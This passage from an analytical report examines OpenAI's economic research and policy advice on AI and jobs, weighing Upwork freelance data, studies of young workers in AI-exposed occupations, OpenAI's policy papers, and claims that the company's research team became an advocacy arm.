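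To test those job counts, Richmond replaced her estimates for Finland with detailed Finnish data, and no group's share moved by more than 0.85 percentage points. This supports the counts, but the test didn't check the labels. Unlike in the US report, she didn't compare the groups with actual ChatGPT use.

One of her European examples shows a problem with both versions. She estimates that demand for travel agents' output is elastic, so lower prices could bring in new customers. But those customers might plan their trips with ChatGPT instead of using an agent, in which case demand for travel planning would grow while the occupation shrank. The elasticity estimates measure demand for an occupation's output, but not whether people will keep buying it from that occupation.

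### Freelance work on Upwork

Freelance marketplaces are a good place to look for that kind of substitution, because a client who can do a job with AI doesn't have to post it. In November 2026 OpenAI and Upwork, a large online freelance marketplace, published *Work at the Frontier: AI’s effect on freelance work*. They compared what people use ChatGPT for with what people hire freelancers to do, and examined how demand for freelancers changed as AI use grew. They found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work.

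MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) uses data through April 2026 to compare AI-related postings with others in the same subcategory and month, excluding the top 1% of prices. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings, but the midpoint of the posted hourly range was only 1.5% higher. Among hourly contracts that led to paid work, AI-related ones involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

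The simplest reading is that AI-related projects are bigger, while an hour of work on them pays about the same. But these are associations, and they describe only the jobs that clients still post. If clients now use ChatGPT for small jobs, the remaining projects will be larger on average even if freelancers have less work overall. There is evidence that this is happening. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), Upwork's managers acknowledged on an earnings call that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Huxiu also reported that the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% across the whole market. Contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the first quarter, but average revenue per contract fell by 13%.

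Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA studied the same marketplace without OpenAI's involvement, following 49,610 freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rates became better ones, so an excellent record may count for less against a cheaper competitor.

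Upwork and OpenAI both had a commercial interest in the November findings. Upwork makes its money from freelance contracts and needs investors to believe that AI will create more of them. It is also an OpenAI customer, and said in a customer story reposted by moomoo that it wanted to become an "OpenAI shop". OpenAI benefits if people see its products as creating work. These interests help explain why the two companies put larger budgets in the headline. They don't make the numbers wrong, and the tiny difference in hourly rates does little to promote either company.

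### Chatterji at Sintra and the outside evidence

On June 30, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced the European results, Chatterji spoke at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. He argued that AI will not necessarily replace a task that is exposed to it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI economist avers AI does not replace human labour*. He said early fears of job losses had not come true, and gave software development as an example. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears* reported the stronger claim that jobs data contradict the common fear of AI putting people out of work.

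His point about exposure is sound, and OpenAI's researchers have made it since 2023. The claim about jobs data is reasonably well supported for the workforce as a whole. beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* reports that in October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no sign that exposure was related to changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI became widespread. In an article for Brookings, the researchers described the labor market as broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* adds that the length of unemployment in highly exposed jobs also remained stable.

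The claim is much weaker for people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for firm-level shocks. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate work rather than assist with it. These results are from the November 2025 version, which covers data through September 2025. The researchers released a revision in August 2026.

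*Graduating into Disruption*, a September 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, similarly reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, and that their earnings fell by 13%. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. A graduate who wanted an office job but now works in a shop is employed, so an unemployment rate would not count her.

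These findings are compatible with a stable labor market overall. If workers aged 22 to 25 made up 8% of an occupation, a 16% fall in their number would reduce its total employment by only 1.3%, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. Chatterji can therefore be right about total employment while young people in exposed fields have good reason to worry.

Pay may be changing too, but the evidence conflicts. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used data on what people do with Anthropic's Claude to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment, but estimated a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023, mostly among the lowest-paid workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found instead that employers adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay. Edlich and Slok's result needs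 some caution, both because they work for the asset manager Apollo and because wages at the bottom had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so a slowdown there may owe little to AI.

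## Policy proposals, advice to governments and the dispute over independence

Most of OpenAI's economic policy advice comes from Global Affairs, its policy and government relations department, rather than from Chatterji's team. Chris Lehane, a longtime political operative, runs the department. Chatterji has also put his name to some of the advice. In 2025, a departing member of his team described a tension between doing research and advocating for the company.

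### The Economic Blueprint, January 2025

Lehane signed OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), which asked the federal government to spare AI companies a patchwork of state rules and help them build infrastructure. One of its main economic proposals was to create AI Economic Zones, where governments would speed up permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors. It also proposed "federal backstops", under which the government would commit in advance to buying some of what a new project produces, or improve the credit of the companies borrowing to build it. This would attract more investors, but taxpayers would share the losses if demand for AI fell short. Under a third proposal, AI companies would have to give computing power to public universities, and those in Kansas, for example, might use it for research on farming.

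Lehane promised tens of thousands of skilled-trade jobs. The detailed numbers come from an OpenAI analysis that predates Chatterji's appointment. OpenAI's *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025) estimates that a five-gigawatt data center campus would require about $100 billion and create roughly 14,000 construction jobs and 4,000 permanent ones. That is about $25 million for each permanent job. The campuses would employ many electricians for a few years, but they are an expensive way to create lasting jobs, even allowing for extra work at local suppliers. The economics team's research on ChatGPT use and occupations has little bearing on permits or loan guarantees.

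### Two papers on jobs, autumn 2025

OpenAI published *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* without a byline in September 2025. The paper promotes two of the company's own projects. OpenAI Certifications would certify the AI skills of 10 million Americans by 2030, and the OpenAI Jobs Platform would match people with those skills to employers. OpenAI also asked employers to give every worker an AI assistant and paid training time, and policymakers to fund training through colleges, unions and community groups.

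The best evidence in the paper is a study of 5,179 customer support agents, in which an AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14% on average and 34% for novices. The study shows that AI can help beginners who already have a job, but not whether employers will keep hiring beginners. The paper's main text reported that AI was helping software developers rather than replacing them. OpenAI put the most worrying evidence about hiring in a footnote, which acknowledged that the first version of a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found a relative decline of about 13% in the employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations. OpenAI called this "important early evidence" and said it was reviewing the methodology.

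The paper also gives examples of how jobs could evolve, which OpenAI labelled as illustrations rather than predictions. A bookkeeper becomes a "financial records coordinator" and a customer support agent becomes a "customer care specialist". Seven months later, Richmond's AI Jobs Transition Framework was less reassuring about customer service, which she judged does not need a person.

In October, Chatterji signed the foreword to a second paper, OpenAI's *AI at Work* (2025), and was more direct about the risks. He wrote that some jobs would disappear. He discussed the evidence on young workers in the main text and warned that the trend could "push the first rung of the career ladder out of reach" for many graduates. He also reported that OpenAI's newest models matched or beat professionals on about half the tasks in GDPval, the company's test of economically valuable work, and said the result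 "surprised even me".

The main proposal was a network of AI Talent Hubs, local organizations that would bring employers, colleges and unions together to design training and would then track whether trainees found jobs and kept them. OpenAI adapted the idea from a model already used in semiconductor manufacturing, the industry Chatterji had worked on in the White House. It also suggested opening two federal research programs for small businesses, worth more than $4 billion a year, to companies that want to adopt AI.

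The team's research gives more support to the worry that AI will take jobs than to AI training as the remedy. If models can already do half of a set of professional tasks, teaching people to use the models may help some of them, but it is hard to see how it helps a graduate whose first job would have consisted of those tasks. The team's studies measure what people do with ChatGPT and do not test whether an AI certificate helps anyone get hired.

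Chatterji also overstated one of his own results when he summed up ChatGPT's value at work as "more ask than task". In the team's usage study, published a month earlier, requests for finished work had clearly outnumbered questions in on-the-job use. The slogan fits personal use much better. OpenAI had advised in September against judging AI by hours saved alone, but the October paper repeated the 95 minutes a day that Pennsylvania's state workers reported saving, this time as a figure the state government had "found".

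### Industrial policy for superintelligence, April 2026

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which went well beyond training. The paper contains 20 ideas for governments preparing for superintelligence, AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. Eleven of the ideas concern the economy. Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that the Global Affairs team wrote the paper. According to OpenAI's newsletter from the same day, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the company's "policy and researcher teams" developed the ideas together, but OpenAI didn't say which researchers.

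The most ambitious idea is a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left the financing for policymakers and AI companies to work out. Gardels pointed out in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has elsewhere suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of the market value of large companies, payable in shares. Under that tax, a company worth $1 trillion would owe $25 billion in shares every year. If the fund never sold any, it would own more than a fifth of the company after ten years.

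OpenAI also wanted higher taxes on large capital gains, on companies' sustained profits from AI and on automated labor, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Social Security depends on taxes on wages, so it would lose revenue if AI shifted income from workers to shareholders. OpenAI also proposed a safety net of cash assistance, training vouchers and more flexible unemployment benefits that would expand automatically when indicators of disruption crossed set thresholds and stop when conditions improved. Employers and unions would test a 32-hour week at full pay and keep it if productivity held up.

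The economics team has not tested any of these ideas, and its research covers the next few years rather than a world with superintelligence. But that research does show how hard it would be to design the automatic safety net. Richmond found that unemployment had risen less in occupations exposed to AI than in others. A trigger tied to unemployment in exposed occupations would probably not have gone off by early 2026, even though young workers in those occupations were already faring worse. A trigger tied to the hiring of graduates might have worked better, but an ordinary recession would also set it off.

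Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, praised the paper's proposal for portable benefits, which would let workers keep health insurance and pensions when they change jobs. But he argued that its proposed taxes would discourage investment and research, and that governments already manage public pension money badly. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, told Goldman that senators had heard most of the ideas in 2023 and 2024, and that the hard part was building mechanisms to carry them out.

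The more damaging criticism is about OpenAI's own conduct. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, pointed out that the company had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that included audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster, all of which resemble ideas in the April paper. He acknowledged that OpenAI may have objected to the details, or to a state regulating AI at all. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, considered the paper a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones, but noted that Leading the Future, a political action committee whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was campaigning against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the ideas would be so politically difficult to enact that merely publishing them amounted to "cover for regulatory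 nihilism". He suggested that the AI industry spend its lobbying money on them instead.

Lehane answered that OpenAI was promoting the policies in the states, where they had a better chance than in Congress. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) nevertheless concluded that AI companies can propose sweeping ideas that won't be adopted and "still claim they warned Washington". OpenAI also offered research grants of up to $100,000 to support the discussion and had received more than 400 responses by June 9, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanies the paper.

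The company's public policy agenda of June 3, 2026, also published by Global Affairs, shows its priorities more clearly. OpenAI (2026) endorsed the New York law, which partly answers Calvin. In the workforce section, the company says it "supports" training, regional AI hubs, help for small businesses and measures to make AI's effects on work more transparent. These are mostly the proposals of autumn 2025, and the team's public usage data do contribute to the last of them. The wealth fund, tax reform, portable benefits and automatic safety nets appear only as part of a "more ambitious" agenda that OpenAI is committed to developing with policymakers. The section doesn't mention the shorter working week. Leicht's criticism therefore still has force, because OpenAI is much more definite about policies that would spread the use of its products than about those that would cost it money.

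### Data for Washington and advice for Europe

OpenAI also gives governments data. It is one of 41 founding partners of the AI Workforce Hub, which the U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page describes as a research and development lab combining public and private data on AI and work. Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, said he needed the companies because "the government does not have the data," according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). Response rates to official surveys have fallen sharply, and many of the partners had never shared such data with the federal government, according to CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights* (2026).

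Sonderling promised to make the findings public. They could be very useful, but they can't replace a statistical agency's survey, which uses a sample chosen to represent the whole workforce, because OpenAI can only describe people who use its products. The founding partners also don't include Anthropic, which has the most comparable usage data, or ADP, the source of the payroll data on young workers. Sonderling expects AI to assist workers and create jobs, so it will matter whether the Hub publishes results that contradict this view.

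Chatterji spoke at a POLITICO event in Brussels on June 29, 2026, the day OpenAI released Richmond's European results. He said each EU country needs its own plan for AI's effects on work. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, which relayed POLITICO's story, he reasoned that AI will affect service-based economies differently from manufacturing-based ones. He described national plans as a complement to EU action.

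The advice is sensible, but Richmond's national figures are weak support for it because they leave out institutional differences, such as those in licensing and public budgets. Chatterji's most useful suggestion was that governments fund experiments to find out which programs work, as well as the programs themselves. They could start by testing the AI training that OpenAI has repeatedly recommended.

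The next day Chatterji made a more reassuring case to central bankers at Sintra. 杨, in *AI会带来失业？*, reported that he told them about his father, also an economist, who had run regressions on a mainframe with punch cards until he got his first office computer in 1985. The computer made his father more productive instead of replacing him. His father's job is a fair example of one that looked exposed and survived, but the job of punching cards would be a less reassuring example.

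### The charge that research became advocacy

In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of the economics team had left, including Tom Cunningham, a co-author of the ChatGPT usage study, who left in September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Cunningham wrote in an internal farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". He now works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

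Some retellings of Cunningham's charge were stronger than the words quoted from him. In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Landymore wrote that Cunningham had described the team as moving away from real research and acting as a propaganda arm. Landymore also reported a separate allegation, from an unnamed economist who had worked with OpenAI, that the company was increasingly publishing work that glorified its technology.

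Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's departure in an internal message. He wrote that he was not against discussing "hard subjects", but that OpenAI should also "build solutions". Because OpenAI puts AI into the world as well as studying it, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Rob Friedlander, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company suppressed research. He told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits.

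Kwon's argument is reasonable up to a point. A company that may put people out of work should do more than publish the numbers, a duty universities don't have. But the same argument could justify holding back a finding until OpenAI has a solution to announce with it, and for some job losses it may never have one. In the October paper, which shows Kwon's approach in practice, Chatterji described the threat to young workers frankly, then recommended OpenAI's own academy and certifications as part of the response.

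The evidence that OpenAI actually suppressed research is thinner. Neither eWeek nor Landymore identifies a finding that OpenAI refused to publish, and the sources other than Cunningham are anonymous. People who work in the industry have good reasons to stay anonymous, though, and Brundage had complained about limits on publication a year earlier. OpenAI has also published uncomfortable results. Chatterji's warning about graduates can't have been a response to WIRED's report, because it appeared two months before. In April 2026 the team published its estimate that 18% of US jobs are at higher risk of automation.

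These publications show that OpenAI doesn't block all bad news, but they can't show what it withheld. If a team does ten studies and its employer releases the six most favorable, all six may be accurate and readers will still get a false picture. Outsiders can't check for this because OpenAI doesn't publish a list of the studies the team has started. The charge of advocacy is therefore much easier to support from the public record than the charge of suppression. The chief economist has promoted company products in a policy paper and summarized his own data too favorably, and neither claim depends on an anonymous source.

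Public pessimism would not make a company neutral either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win favorable regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both have commercial reasons to care how people imagine the future of work, so their data deserve more weight than the optimism or pessimism of their public statements.

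Zoë Hitzig, another co-author of the usage study, resigned in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Her complaint was about advertising in ChatGPT, so it is not evidence that the company blocked economic research.

### Outside researchers and the right to publish

Independent economists with access to OpenAI's data could do a lot to settle the matter if they were free to publish what they found. In June 2026 OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange to produce what it called "credible, independent evidence" on AI's economic effects (OpenAI 2026). Some of the questions it invited are awkward, such as which workers AI displaces, who fails to benefit and whether AI concentrates market power.

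OpenAI chose the projects itself, partly by how well they fitted its own team's priorities. The first group of 19 researchers, including Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, Edward Miguel of Berkeley and Daniel Björkegren of Columbia, is working on 14 projects. Each project gets a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for a research assistant, so a year-long project would receive $115,000. The researchers sign a nondisclosure agreement and get approved usage data, but never conversations. They or their assistants must do the analysis themselves, so at least OpenAI's economists don't produce the results for them.

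The terms protect researchers' independence least when it comes to publication. OpenAI promises researchers independence in designing and analyzing their studies, but they must share intermediate findings with the company and submit any publication to its review, which checks for "accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance, and appropriate context". Checking for privacy is normal with confidential data. "Appropriate context" is much broader, and could cover a dispute about how prominently a paper should mention job losses. The published terms set no deadline for the review, and they neither give OpenAI an explicit veto nor give researchers a right to publish without its consent. A memo counts as the required written output, so a project could meet its obligations without a public paper. The terms are preliminary, and the contracts researchers sign may be clearer.

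The three economists in residence are closer to the company. Annie Liang of Northwestern, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School work on the team part-time and lead their own research. OpenAI doesn't say on its page about them whether they need permission to publish. In October 2025 Chatterji supported his case for ChatGPT's value with what he called an "independent" estimate, by Collis and Brynjolfsson, that generative AI was worth nearly $100 billion a year to consumers. Now that Collis works for the team, Chatterji could not call Collis's new research on the subject independent.
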